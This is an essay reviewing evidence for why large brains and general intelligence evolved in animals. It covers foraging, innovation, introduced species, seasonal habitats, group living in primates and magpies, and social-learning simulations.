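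The argument that extractive foraging favors general intelligence is stronger for an animal that cracks nuts in one month, digs up roots in another and pulls grubs out of wood in a third. Each food needs a different technique, and no single claw or beak suits all of them. An animal whose food is always enclosed in the same way doesn't need general intelligence to extract it. An anteater, for example, can rely on strong claws and a long tongue.

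Burkart and colleagues report that brain size is correlated with extractive foraging across primate species, but it is hard to tell whether extractive foraging, such as opening shells, led to greater intelligence or resulted from it. Reader's comparison of 62 primates doesn't help, because it counted extractive foraging as one of five signs of intelligence. The same comparison gives little support to the fruit explanation. In *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, Lefebvre (2013) reports that the variety of a species' diet and the share of fruit in it fell on a separate component from the five signs of intelligence. The share of fruit is a crude measure, though, since it doesn't reflect how far apart the trees are or how irregularly their fruit ripens.

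### Inventing new behaviour

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals invent or learn a response when conditions change, such as when the usual food runs out or an unfamiliar predator arrives. The new behaviour buffers the animal against the change.

If this is right, large-brained species should invent new behaviour more often than others. In 1921 people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. By 1949 observers had reported the habit from hundreds of places in England, Wales and Ireland. Lefebvre notes that for decades researchers studied how such habits spread, but hardly any asked why tits had started this one. His laboratory later collected more than 2,300 published reports of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques.

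Even after the laboratory corrected for how much research attention each group gets, crows and ravens had innovation counts more than eight standard deviations above the average bird genus. In Simon Reader's similar collection for primates, chimpanzees were four standard deviations above the average. The counts also agree with experiments on species from seven bird families, in which differences in innovation correlated with errors in reversal learning.

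Innovation is linked to brain size, but only modestly. Relative brain size explained 13.4% of the differences between bird families in the variety of new techniques, a correlation of about 0.37. In primates, it explained 13–18% of the differences in innovation and similar measures. Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, traced the link in birds to new techniques rather than new foods. That makes sense, since trying an unfamiliar berry takes less ingenuity than getting into a bottle.

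Innovation may also depend on need. Lefebvre reports that low-ranking primates innovate more often than those of middle or high rank, perhaps because dominant animals keep them away from the best food.

### Animals released in new places

People have released animals in foreign countries for centuries, and records of these releases allow a better test of the hypothesis. Each species already had its brain size when people released it, so success in the new place can't have enlarged its brain.

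Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, analysed more than 440 introductions of 66 mammal species. About three-quarters of these led to a lasting population. Absolute brain size made no difference, but species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often (p = 0.029). The link was stronger when they adjusted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species normally uses (p = 0.005). It remained significant, but barely, when they left out species introduced only once and the deer genus *Cervus*, which people have introduced more often than any other (p = 0.045).

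Large-brained mammals may have succeeded partly because they live longer. A small founding population can die out by chance, but this is less likely if its adults rarely die. The team adjusted for the number of offspring per year but not for lifespan. They suggest that large brains themselves reduce deaths, in which case longer life would be part of how large brains protect a population. Their data can't show whether this is right or whether long-lived species do well for other reasons and also tend to have large brains.

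Innovation itself also predicts success. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (Wang and Liu, 2021) used a much larger sample of 12,269 records, covering 247 bird species in 199 countries or regions. Species with more reported innovations established themselves more often, and only the number of birds released was a stronger predictor. New techniques again seemed to matter more than new foods.

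However, Wang and Liu found no correlation between innovation and brain size in the 144 species for which they had both measures (r = −0.05). This is a problem for the hypothesis, in which the brain is the source of the new behaviour. The lack of correlation may be due to how they counted innovations. They used the total number reported for each species, and the five other factors in their model did not include research effort. People report more innovations in common, familiar birds, which may also settle more easily. This bias would weaken their positive result as well as the null one.

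Evidence from other animals is mixed. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes John Drake's analysis of 39 introduced fish species, in which parental investment and fecundity predicted success but brain size did not. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that larger-brained parrots were more likely to breed in the United States (p = 0.34). Only the time since first introduction mattered. But parrots all have fairly large brains, so a comparison among them is less likely to find an effect.

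According to *Smart Moves*, larger-brained species of amphibians and reptiles did better in six of seven regions of the world, but smaller-brained species did better in Australasia. The paper suggests that food is scarcer there, so a large brain uses more energy than the animal can spare.

### Lean seasons can favour either kind of brain

A lean season can make intelligence more useful, but it can also make a large brain impossible to feed. Suppose a small-brained dune hen needs 50 units of food a day and a large-brained one needs 55. In one valley, the usual winter foods supply only 45 units, but the large-brained hen works out how to reach grubs deep in fallen wood, which supply another 15. It survives on 60 units, while the small-brained hen starves. In the next valley, the usual foods supply 52 units and snow puts all other food out of reach, so the small-brained hen survives and the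 large-brained one starves.

The two effects could cancel out in a comparison of brain size with the harshness of winter across many valleys of both kinds. That may be why *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* found no correlation between the relative brain size of living primates and the seasonality of their habitats, either overall or within three major groups. But the result would be the same if seasons had no effect on brain size.

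Janneke van Woerden and colleagues developed a way to separate the effects, and Graber, van Schaik and Isler (2016) applied it to several orders of mammals. The method uses two measures of seasonality. Environmental seasonality is how much plant growth in the habitat varies over the year, and experienced seasonality is how much the animal's energy intake varies. The buffer is the first minus the second. If plant growth varies by 60% and an animal's intake by only 20%, its buffer is 40 percentage points.

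If lean seasons limit brain size, species whose food intake varies a lot over the year should have small brains. If large brains help animals cope with lean seasons, larger-brained species should be better at keeping their intake steady when the food supply changes. Burkart and colleagues report that monkeys and apes show this buffering, but lemurs, rodents and omnivorous carnivores do not.

The two effects are still not fully separate, because the buffer is calculated from the animal's intake. Suppose a monkey species in a very seasonal forest eats something that happens to be available all year. Its steady intake would support a large brain and also produce a large buffer, without the monkey doing anything clever. The negative results for lemurs and the other groups count somewhat against this explanation, since the same calculation did not produce the pattern in them.

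### Two ways for a bird to survive the winter

In birds, large brains are associated with variable habitats. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured brain size in 1,217 species by filling museum skulls with lead shot. They used 15 years of satellite images to measure how much plant growth varied where each species lives. Among birds that stay in one region all year, brains were larger relative to body size where plant growth varied more between seasons and between years, and where snow lasted longer.

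Variation between years is more relevant to general intelligence than variation between seasons. Winter comes every year, so selection can favor an inherited response to it, but a bird can't inherit a specific response to a drought that comes at irregular intervals. In the far north, these kinds of variation occur together, which makes them hard to separate. Sayol and colleagues therefore also examined a second component, which mainly reflected differences between years at lower latitudes. It was also associated with larger brains.

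Environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the variation in brain size overall, but 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls. Chickens, grouse and their relatives did not fit the pattern.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, explain why the grouse are different. In most of the world, most resident bird species have relative brain sizes near the middle of the range. In the coldest and most variable regions, resident species fall into two groups, a larger one with large brains and a smaller one with small brains, with almost no species in between. A straight line fitted to such data will make the effect of climate look weak even if it is strong.

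The small-brained birds in these regions have large bodies and produce many young. They eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow but take a large gut to digest. A grouse therefore doesn't need to be inventive in winter, and its gut uses energy that a larger brain would need. Migration is another way to survive the winter without a large brain. Sayol and colleagues found that migrants have smaller brains than residents, and that species that travel further have even smaller brains.

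### Whether the brain or the habitat came first

A correlation between large brains and variable habitats could arise in two ways. Birds may have evolved larger brains after moving into variable regions, which would mean that these habitats helped to produce large brains. Or only birds that already had large brains may have been able to settle there, in which case large brains are useful in variable habitats but their origin needs another explanation.

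Sayol and colleagues reconstructed the evolution of bird brain size. Their results were consistent with larger brains evolving after birds moved into variable habitats, but they could not rule out the opposite order. Work by Fristoe and Botero suggested that the brains often came first. According to Birding Wire, they found that large-brained birds survived better in variable habitats, but that large brains had often evolved in stable ones.

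Islands give some of the clearest evidence that birds can evolve larger brains after moving to a new habitat. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (listed in *How to behave when marooned*) compared more than 1,900 bird species and found that island species had larger brains than their mainland relatives. It also found that the ancestors of island birds had brains no larger than those of birds that stayed on the mainland. Large-brained families were no more likely to have species on islands, and a separate study of 40 crow and raven species found no such link either. So the difference must mostly have evolved on the islands.

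This doesn't contradict the studies of released animals, because birds that colonise an island naturally have to reach it themselves, and small-brained pigeons and rails are good at that. It is less clear what enlarged the brains. Conditions on islands can change unpredictably from year to year, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis requires. But islands also often have fewer predators, and the life-history filter would favour larger brains there even if conditions were stable.

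### Do cleverer individuals live longer?

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* compared death rates in more than 300 wild populations of 220 bird species and found that adults died less often in species with larger brains. The life-history filter predicts the same correlation with cause and effect reversed, since only species whose adults already survive well can evolve a large brain. Comparing individuals within one species avoids this problem.

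In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert for attention, problem-solving, learning, reversal learning and self-control. These mice have to survive a dry summer with little food before they can breed. The team recorded which mice were still alive on 15 July, at the start of the breeding season.

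There was no sign of g. No two tests correlated significantly, and the first principal component explained 20.4% of the variance. Even with six unrelated scores, it would explain at least 17%. Scores on that component did not predict survival (p = 0.52), but scores on some individual tests did. Mice that quickly learned to push through a door to get back to their nest lived longer, as did mice that needed fewer attempts to reach around a transparent barrier for food. Males that did well at reversal learning also lived longer.

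However, mice that were better at pulling lids off small wells to get food died sooner. Of all the tests, this one is the most like what ornithologists count as innovation, so its result is the hardest to reconcile with the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Rochais and colleagues suggest that bold mice may open more lids and also take more risks. They add that the laboratory test may have had little to do with the animals' normal lives.

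All of these results are fragile. In the door test, 122 of the 135 mice succeeded at the first try and kept succeeding, so the test distinguished only the other 13. The survival analysis for the barrier test included only 31 mice. The team checked 24 possible links with survival, including links that depended on sex, age or weight. About one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and four did, with p-values between 0.033 and 0.045.

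Other field studies also give mixed results. Rochais and colleagues describe early bird studies in which good problem-solvers laid more eggs or had more mates. Male song sparrows with larger song repertoires, which tend to go with breeding success, did better at a barrier task but no better at learning a colour or a movement. An earlier study of striped mice linked survival to spatial memory in males and to quick attention to a predator in females. The evidence from individuals therefore favours particular abilities, which differ between animals, more than general intelligence. But small samples and noisy tests would hide a modest advantage of general intelligence, and most studies cover only a year or two, so they could easily miss an ability that matters mainly in rare bad years.

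### Food-storing birds

The best evidence that cognition affects survival in the wild comes from a specialised ability, the spatial memory that helps mountain chickadees survive the winter. Finding stored food is demanding, and the birds have to remember new locations each time they hide more.

A specialised mechanism is still enough for storing food, because storing birds have faced the same problem every winter for thousands of generations: remembering where the food is hidden. Lefebvre, drawing on Chiappe and MacDonald, contrasts this with innovation. Natural selection can produce a specialised memory when winters repeatedly kill the birds that are poor at storing, but an animal that innovates faces a different problem each time.

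Whether an animal needs a general mechanism therefore depends more on whether the same method keeps working than on how much the animal has to remember. A memory for places would serve a dune hen and her descendants well if they stored beetles every autumn. But if the stores often rotted, and she had to open seed cases one winter and dig for snails the next, that memory would be of little use and she would need a more general mechanism.

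Changing problems favour a larger brain only if a cleverer hen could reach extra food that provides more energy than the extra brain tissue uses. Even then, a simpler solution may be available. A hen that could digest pine needles would not need to open seed cases or dig for snails.

Some animals have both kinds of mechanism. Fristoe and Botero list food storing among the ways large-brained northern birds get through the winter. Tits, the group that includes chickadees, rank eighth among 362 bird genera for innovation, although some of the reported innovations come from blue tits, which don't store food. Ravens are a clearer case because they hide food and remember where they put it, and they also worked out how to pull up meat that Heinrich had hung on a string.

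## Living in groups: rivals and partners as the problem to be solved

An animal that lives in a group has to deal with its companions as well as with food and weather. Companions may steal its food, side with it in a fight or drive it away from a mate. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, these demands are the main reason some lineages became more intelligent.

Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, trace the idea that intelligence evolved to handle life in groups to papers by Chance and Mead in 1953 and by the primatologist Alison Jolly in 1966. Jolly had watched lemurs in Madagascar, which live in groups much as monkeys do but are far less skilled with objects. She concluded that social life came first and that primate intelligence grew out of it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the idea famous in 1976.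 Apes could solve hard problems in laboratories, yet wild apes seemed to find food quite easily, so Humphrey proposed that they needed their intelligence mainly for dealing with each other.

### Rivals that improve

A social problem gets harder as an animal gets cleverer, because its rivals get cleverer too, whereas a food problem stays the same. Suppose dune hens get 5 units of food a day from seeds in hard cases. One step of extra brain growth adds 3 units a day, a second adds 1.5 and a third adds 0.4, while the extra brain tissue from each step uses 1 unit a day. Selection favours the first two steps, but the third brings in less food than it uses, so brain growth stops after the second.

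Suppose the hens also hide beetles and steal from each other, and each pair of neighbours competes for 10 units a day. Equally clever neighbours get 5 each, but a hen who is one step ahead gets 7 and leaves her neighbour 3. The first hen to gain a step collects 2 extra units and uses only 1, so her descendants spread. Once every hen has that step, neighbours get 5 each again, and the next step brings the same gain as the first.

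After three steps, each hen still gets 5 units of beetles but uses 3 of them on extra brain tissue, so every hen is worse off than at the start. A hen with a slightly smaller brain would save 1 unit on brain tissue but lose 2 units of beetles, so selection doesn't reverse the change. Humphrey compared this to a ratchet. The process stops if the next step uses more than 2 units, if the hens can't feed chicks with such large brains, or if strength rather than cleverness decides who gets the beetles.

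When members of the same species compete by outwitting each other, any improvement in intelligence that spreads makes their rivals cleverer too. Predators and prey can also push each other to improve, but the improvement may be physical, such as better wings in hawks.

Such a race could favour general intelligence in particular. If thieves always follow a hen to her store, she can defeat them with an inherited habit of hiding beetles only when she is alone. But if the thieves learn to watch from behind a bush, the habit stops working within a generation, and a hen who can work out a new tactic does better. Burkart and colleagues list social and environmental unpredictability among the conditions that should favour general intelligence over modules.

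Partners create weaker feedback than rivals do, because a clever ally is usually more useful than a stupid one. But animals still have to choose allies, coordinate with them and remember how they behaved, and may compete for the best ones.

### Group size and the primate brain

Researchers can't easily measure how well animals outwit each other, so most have used group size as a stand-in for social demands. A monkey in a group of 5 has 4 relationships of its own, and a monkey in a group of 50 has 49. If a monkey also has to know who supports whom, it must keep track of every pair, which means 10 pairs in the small group and 1,225 in the large one.

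In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates by neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Genera with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, but the ratio was unrelated to the share of fruit in the diet. Group size is only a rough measure of social demands. The correlation also doesn't test the arms race itself, because large groups could favour a better memory for companions even if no animal tried to outwit another.

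Alex DeCasien found Dunbar's graphs convincing at first, but then noticed that two later studies contradicted each other (*Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, 2017). One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species whose groups contain several breeding males and females. Both results were presented as support for the social hypothesis. If either result can count as support, the hypothesis needs a clearer account of which social systems are demanding.

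DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, therefore repeated the comparison with more than 140 species and newer methods. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Neither mating system nor group size predicted brain size after they accounted for body size and ancestry.

DeCasien suggests two explanations. Finding and opening fruit may take more intelligence than eating leaves. Fruit is also richer in energy, so it may make a large brain easier to feed. If the second explanation is right, social life could still be what makes a large brain useful.

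### Why the comparisons disagree

Dunbar compared the neocortex with the rest of the brain, while DeCasien's team compared the whole brain with the body. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, examined 44 published analyses and found that the results depended on which brain measure was used. Social life and cooperation were consistently associated with absolute brain size, neocortex size and the neocortex ratio, while diet was consistently associated with brain size relative to the body.

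Relative brain size can also change because body mass changes. Leaf-eaters need a large gut, which makes them heavier. Across primates, brain size rises roughly with body mass to the power of 0.56, so if a bigger gut makes a monkey 20% heavier, we would expect its brain to be about 11% larger (1.2^0.56). If its brain stays the same size, it will be about 10% smaller than expected for the monkey's body mass.

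Results also depend on which species researchers include. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* describes an apparent link between group life and brain size in carnivores that vanished when researchers left out the dog family. Bears and most members of the weasel family live alone but have fairly large brains. The paper's own data showed no link between social life and overall brain size, but social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part that includes the neocortex.

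The choice of statistical model may be the least obvious problem. Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited traits from a common ancestor, so ten leaf-eating monkey species with one leaf-eating ancestor are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Most recent studies correct for this with a method that assumes brain size adapts instantly to a species' current way of life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, argue that this assumption is wrong. If a lineage began eating leaves only recently, its brain may still be the size of a fruit-eater's, and the usual method would wrongly treat that lineage as evidence against an effect of diet.

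Grabowski and colleagues instead estimated the speed of adaptation from the data. In their first model, a lineage took about 49 million years to move halfway to the brain size that suited it (95% interval 23 million years to infinity). They then tested diet and social life together in 128 species. The best model included leaf specialisation, mating system and group size, which together explained 31% of the variation that remained after body size. Species with more complex social systems tended to have larger brains, while leaf specialists tended to have smaller ones. The team found little sign that fruit itself mattered, and suspects that digesting leaves uses energy that a brain would need.

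In many of their analyses, brain size was still evolving towards a distant optimum, at a rate that depended on diet and social system. An arms race would produce a pattern like this because the optimum would keep moving. Very slow adaptation to a fixed optimum would produce the same pattern, and the analysis can't tell the two apart.

I give this study more weight than DeCasien's because it tests the same two explanations with a more realistic model. Other recent work also suggests that both matter in primates. In *Why big brains?* (2021), diet appeared in all the best models for primates, and two measures of social life had some support. In carnivores, only ecology mattered. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) had already argued that all the main explanations of primate brain size have good evidence and should be combined.

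*Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest review of that hypothesis. It combined 584 results from 103 studies of 17 orders of animals, and found support in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development. The support was similar whether researchers had measured brains or behaviour. But the review did not compare the social hypothesis with explanations based on diet, so it doesn't show whether social life or diet is more important.

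### Self-control in 36 species

Tests of behaviour avoid some of the problems with brain size. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published the largest such comparison. They gave 567 animals from 36 species one or both of two tests of self-control. In one, the animal had to get food from a transparent tube by going round to an open end instead of reaching straight for it. In the other, the experimenter hid food in the same place several times and then moved it in full view, and the animal had to avoid searching the old place. Species with larger brains did better. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

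This is a problem for the social hypothesis, because group life should demand self-control. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* gives the example of a low-ranking animal that must not reach for food in front of a dominant one. One reply is that group size is the wrong measure. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley cite an earlier study in which primates whose groups regularly split and merge showed more self-control than primates in stable groups. Animals in these changing groups have to cope with different companions from one day to the next.

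Another reply is that animals may pass the transparent tube test out of habit, because researchers usually let them learn to go to the open end of an opaque tube first. Crows and ravens also raise a problem for the link with brain size, since in later experiments ravens matched chimpanzees on the tube test despite having far smaller brains. These criticisms weaken the evidence for diet as much as the evidence against group life, because both came from the same scores.

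### Magpies in large and small groups

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing members of one species. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds in Perth. The birds had to reach into a transparent tube without first practising on an opaque one, learn which shade of lid hid cheese, relearn this after the shades were swapped, and remember which of eight wells held food. Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks, and the scores shared a strong common factor.

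The link between group size and test scores developed as the birds grew up. Young magpies from large groups scored no higher than others 100 days after leaving the nest, but they scored higher at 200 days (only 15 birds) and 300 days (only 10). Among 22 adult females, those with higher scores also had more surviving young, whatever the size of their group.

Food is an unlikely explanation, because adults in large groups did not bring more food to each chick and larger birds did not score higher. Clever birds also don't seem to have sought out large groups, since magpies in this population rarely move. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the common factor reflects motivation rather than cognition, since a bird that is keener on cheese might do better on every task. The magpie team's measures of body condition, caution and time spent on the tasks did not explain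 the results, which makes motivation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Only an experiment that changed group size could show that group life caused the difference.

Later work on the same population suggests that growing up in a group improves magpies' learning, but not that it made them evolve greater intelligence. *Heritability of cognitive performance in wild Western Australian magpies* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) compared how quickly young birds and their mothers learned which lid hid food. Heritability estimates at three ages ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, effectively zero, although each came from only 12 to 15 mothers. Group size predicted how fast the young learned at 300 days, but not at 100 or 200. If such differences aren't heritable, selection can't act on them, even though cleverer mothers raise more young.

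Researchers have also tried to identify which part of social life matters for cognition. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), adult magpies that often received aggression in the breeding season learned faster, perhaps because they had more need to recognise the signs of an attack. Adults in conflict with many different group members learned more slowly. Group size was not among the best predictors of performance in the main analysis, but it did predict performance among birds whose groups had stayed about the same size for four years (p = 0.04).

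Young birds gave a somewhat different result. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, found that the faster learners at 300 days had received aggression from more individuals and answered the calls of more individuals. Fledglings from larger groups again did better, but this doesn't independently support the heritability study's result, because both studies tested fledglings from the same population in the same seasons with the same task. Taken together, the magpie studies make it plausible that group life affects cognitive development, but the evidence is weaker than it looked from the first study.

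### General intelligence or social skill

The magpie tests involved no social tasks, so the first study suggests that group life can improve abilities an animal also uses elsewhere. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley report similar evidence from the crow family. The highly social pinyon jay did better than less social relatives at reversal learning and at transitive inference, which is working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C. A jay could use transitive inference to judge a stranger's rank, but the same mechanism could also help it solve other problems.

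Other magpie results suggest that social skill is separate from nonsocial skill. In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) gave 36 birds three nonsocial tasks and one social task, in which they watched a person hide food. The nonsocial tasks loaded on a first component at 0.63 to 0.79, while the social task loaded on it at 0.29 and mainly on a second component. No pair of tasks correlated significantly, and watching a human may not be much like watching another magpie. But the result resembles one in great apes, whose social and nonsocial scores did not correlate.

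Social experience can also improve one ability without affecting others. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, recorded how often magpies met birds from other groups. Magpies with more of these encounters did not score better on any of four food tests. But among 17 birds that heard recorded songs, those with more encounters showed a larger difference between their reactions to one singing stranger and to three. The three-bird recordings were slightly longer and louder, so the magpies may have been responding to length or loudness rather than number, but those cues would still help them judge the strength of a rival group.

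Spotted hyenas are harder to reconcile with the idea that social demands produce general intelligence. They live in clans of up to several dozen. Cubs inherit a rank close to their mother's, and hyenas that join a fight usually support the higher-ranking side. The zoologist Kay Holekamp has pointed out that this society is about as complex as a baboon troop, so if the idea is right, hyenas should be as clever as baboons in other ways. Yet when Holekamp and Sarah Benson-Amram gave wild hyenas a latched steel box with meat inside, only 9 of 62 opened it.

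Benson-Amram and colleagues later gave similar boxes to 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often, but species that live in larger groups did not, and bears, which mostly live alone, did best. Paws and claws probably affected the results, so the boxes did not test intelligence alone. A 2020 study of hyenas by Lily Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp linked larger groups to better self-control, which may be a benefit of group life beyond social skill.

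Marmosets and capuchins are a closer comparison, since both are South American monkeys. Marmosets live in small family groups in which fathers and older siblings carry the infants and share food with them. Capuchin mothers get much less help. In 2010 Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik reviewed experiments on marmosets and their close relatives, and compared the results with those for capuchins and squirrel monkeys. Marmosets and their relatives did better on social tasks, such as learning from others and cooperating, but not on nonsocial ones. Caring for infants together seems to have made these monkeys more attentive to each other without making them better at solving problems in general.

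The break-even model may explain this. A capuchin that already has a general mechanism for finding fruit and cracking nuts can use it for social problems too. A marmoset faces fewer kinds of problems, so it may do better with a few social modules. Orangutans also fit this reasoning. They spend much of their time alone, but they eat many foods that are hard to find or open, and they do about as well as chimpanzees on many nonsocial tests.

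## Learning from others, and how humans came to differ

Adult orangutans live mostly alone, but a young orangutan stays with its mother for years and watches what she eats. By the time it leaves, it knows many foods it never had to discover for itself. Social learning means learning by watching or interacting with others or their products. It can happen without imitation, as when a young ape learns by following its mother to a fruit tree or playing with a stick she has dropped.

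Burkart and colleagues use the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which is based on social learning, to explain how some species could evolve general intelligence. An animal that learns alone may never learn anything useful with a general mechanism, but one that grows up near skilled adults can see what is worth its attention. The same amount of brain tissue then produces useful skills more reliably, so selection can favour a larger brain than if the young had to learn alone.

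Suppose a little extra brain tissue lets a dune hen learn one more feeding technique. The technique brings in 5 units of food a day and the tissue uses 2. If a hen has only a 20% chance of discovering the technique by herself, the tissue brings in 1 unit on average, which is less than it uses, so selection works against it. If watching other hens raises her chance to 60%, the tissue brings in 3 units on average and selection favours it. The break-even point is a 40% chance. The same tissue could hold another technique instead, which is why the hypothesis concerns general intelligence.

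However, the argument works only if the technique is too hard to learn without the extra brain tissue. If any hen could learn it by watching, a small-brained hen would get the 5 units and save the 2. So social learning can also make a large brain less useful.

Social learning also changes which animals selection favours, because it can favour good learners even in a group where hardly any animal invents anything. In 1953 Imo, a young macaque on the Japanese island of Koshima, began washing sweet potatoes, and in 1956 she found a way to wash wheat. Several members of her troop later did the same, although researchers argued for decades over whether they had learned it from each other. If they had, Imo gained little advantage over her companions, but a monkey that was slow to pick up such habits would have fallen behind the rest.

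### Evidence from primates and birds

Primates that often learn from each other also tend to be inventive. Lefebvre reports that chimpanzees and orangutans account for 68% of published cases of social learning in primates. Even after correction for research effort, they are three to four standard deviations above the average, and they also rank near the top for innovation and tool use. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.69 between social learning and brain size across primates, which falls to 0.36 once researchers allow for shared ancestry.

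There is much less evidence from birds. In primates, reports of innovation and of social learning are about equally common, but Lefebvre's laboratory found fewer than 100 reports of birds learning feeding habits from each other, compared with more than 2,300 reports of innovation. This may be partly because social learning is harder to see. A birdwatcher can notice within a minute that a crow is doing something new, but would have to follow several crows for much longer to find out which one learned from which.

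There is also indirect evidence from birds. Species whose young have more carers tend to have larger brains, perhaps because the young have more adults to learn from. But more carers also bring the chicks more food, which could explain the larger brains without any social learning.

None of these correlations shows that social learning came first. A larger brain may make an animal better at every kind of learning, including learning from others. Primates of the same species use tools far more in captivity than in the wild, which is a more direct clue. Burkart and colleagues attribute such differences to what the animals had the chance to learn. If they are right, the same kind of brain can produce many more skills in the right surroundings, as the hypothesis requires. But captive animals also have more free time and face fewer dangers, which could also explain the difference.

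Holekamp and Miikkulainen raised the octopus as an objection to this hypothesis, because octopuses have no opportunity to learn from others. They also argue that social learning can only point an animal towards useful skills, and doesn't explain why selection would reward having many of them. They prefer the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

Both points are fair, but neither refutes the hypothesis. The octopus shows that social learning isn't necessary for flexible behaviour, though it could still make general intelligence easier to evolve. Burkart and colleagues use social learning only to explain why some species could support a larger brain, not why skills are useful. The two hypotheses are compatible, since unpredictable food could make a large brain useful and skilled parents could make it possible to support one.

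### How brains and knowledge could grow together

Muthukrishna and colleagues built a simulation to find out when social learning would enlarge brains, and when it would set off runaway growth, as it may have done in humans. Each simulated animal has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which can't exceed b. It also inherits three learning traits: how likely it is to learn from others rather than alone, how likely it is to learn from adults other than its parent, and how good it is at choosing the best-informed adult.

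A simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 animals. The young first learn either from their parent or alone. They may then learn again, either alone or from other adults, and a tenth of them move to another group. Some die before breeding, with a probability of

(b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ is how much knowledge helps survival. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 2, filling half the brain with knowledge lowers the risk to about 9%, and filling all of it lowers the risk to about 3%. Knowledge also increases births, because better-informed animals usually have more young and better-informed groups can support more members.

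An animal that learns alone acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what its brain can hold. One that learns from another acquires a fraction of what the other knows, called the fidelity of copying. Suppose animals with brains of size 50 can learn 25 units alone, and one exceptional animal knows 40. With a fidelity of 90%, its offspring learns 36 units on average, the next generation learns about 32, and the fifth learns less than 25, so it would do better to learn alone. With a fidelity of 99%, the amount takes 47 generations to fall below 25.

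In the simulation, copies vary around the average, and some learners end up knowing more than the animal they copied. If the next generation learns from the best-informed adults, these lucky improvements can accumulate faster than copying errors destroy them. The growing knowledge then favours larger brains and supports larger groups, which in turn contain more knowledge to copy. Because there is so much to learn, selection also favours a longer youth and better judgement about whom to learn from.

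In most simulations, the animals evolved to learn mainly alone. In a few, they developed cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The team counted a species as having cumulative culture if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone.

The most important condition was copying fidelity. When simulations began with animals that all learned alone, copying had to be nearly perfect for cumulative culture to evolve. When they began with social learners, a fidelity above about 85% was often enough. This helps explain why many animals learn from each other but so few accumulate culture. Copying is of little use while there is little worth copying, so animals that learn alone take over before knowledge can build up.

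The ancestors also had to learn enough on their own to give others something to copy, but not so much that copying had no advantage. Knowledge had to improve survival enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a large brain, as it might where a simple technique gives access to a lot of food.

The last condition was how unequally the animals bred. If the best-informed animals had nearly all the young, large-brained animals that learned alone quickly took over. This left the population with too little variation for social learning to spread, and the population often died out. If knowledge made no difference to who bred, selection was too weak. Cumulative culture was most likely when knowledge gave only a slight advantage in breeding, as it might in a species where most adults form pairs.

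The team also compared its simulated species with real primates. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning and 0.42 among those that learned mainly alone. An older study of real primates found correlations between 0.48 and 0.61. The model could therefore explain why brain size is linked to group size in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed mammals, which seem to learn less from each other.

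This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. DeCasien's team found no such link in primates, so the model may be matching a pattern that isn't there. The simulated correlation between brain size and social learning, also 0.72, is little further evidence. To imitate field reports, the modelers multiplied each species' rate of social learning by its group size, which produced almost the same measure as group size itself (a correlation of 0.98). The model did worse on the length of the juvenile period, whose correlation with brain size was only 0.17 in the simulation but 0.61 in real primates. However, the simulation measured only extra learning from adults other than the parent, not the whole juvenile period.

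*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes another simulation that produced runaway growth. This growth was more likely when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the whole group. It also required a way of life in which animals occasionally invented useful behaviours that were hard to learn. These simulations show that such feedback is possible, but not that it happened in our ancestors.

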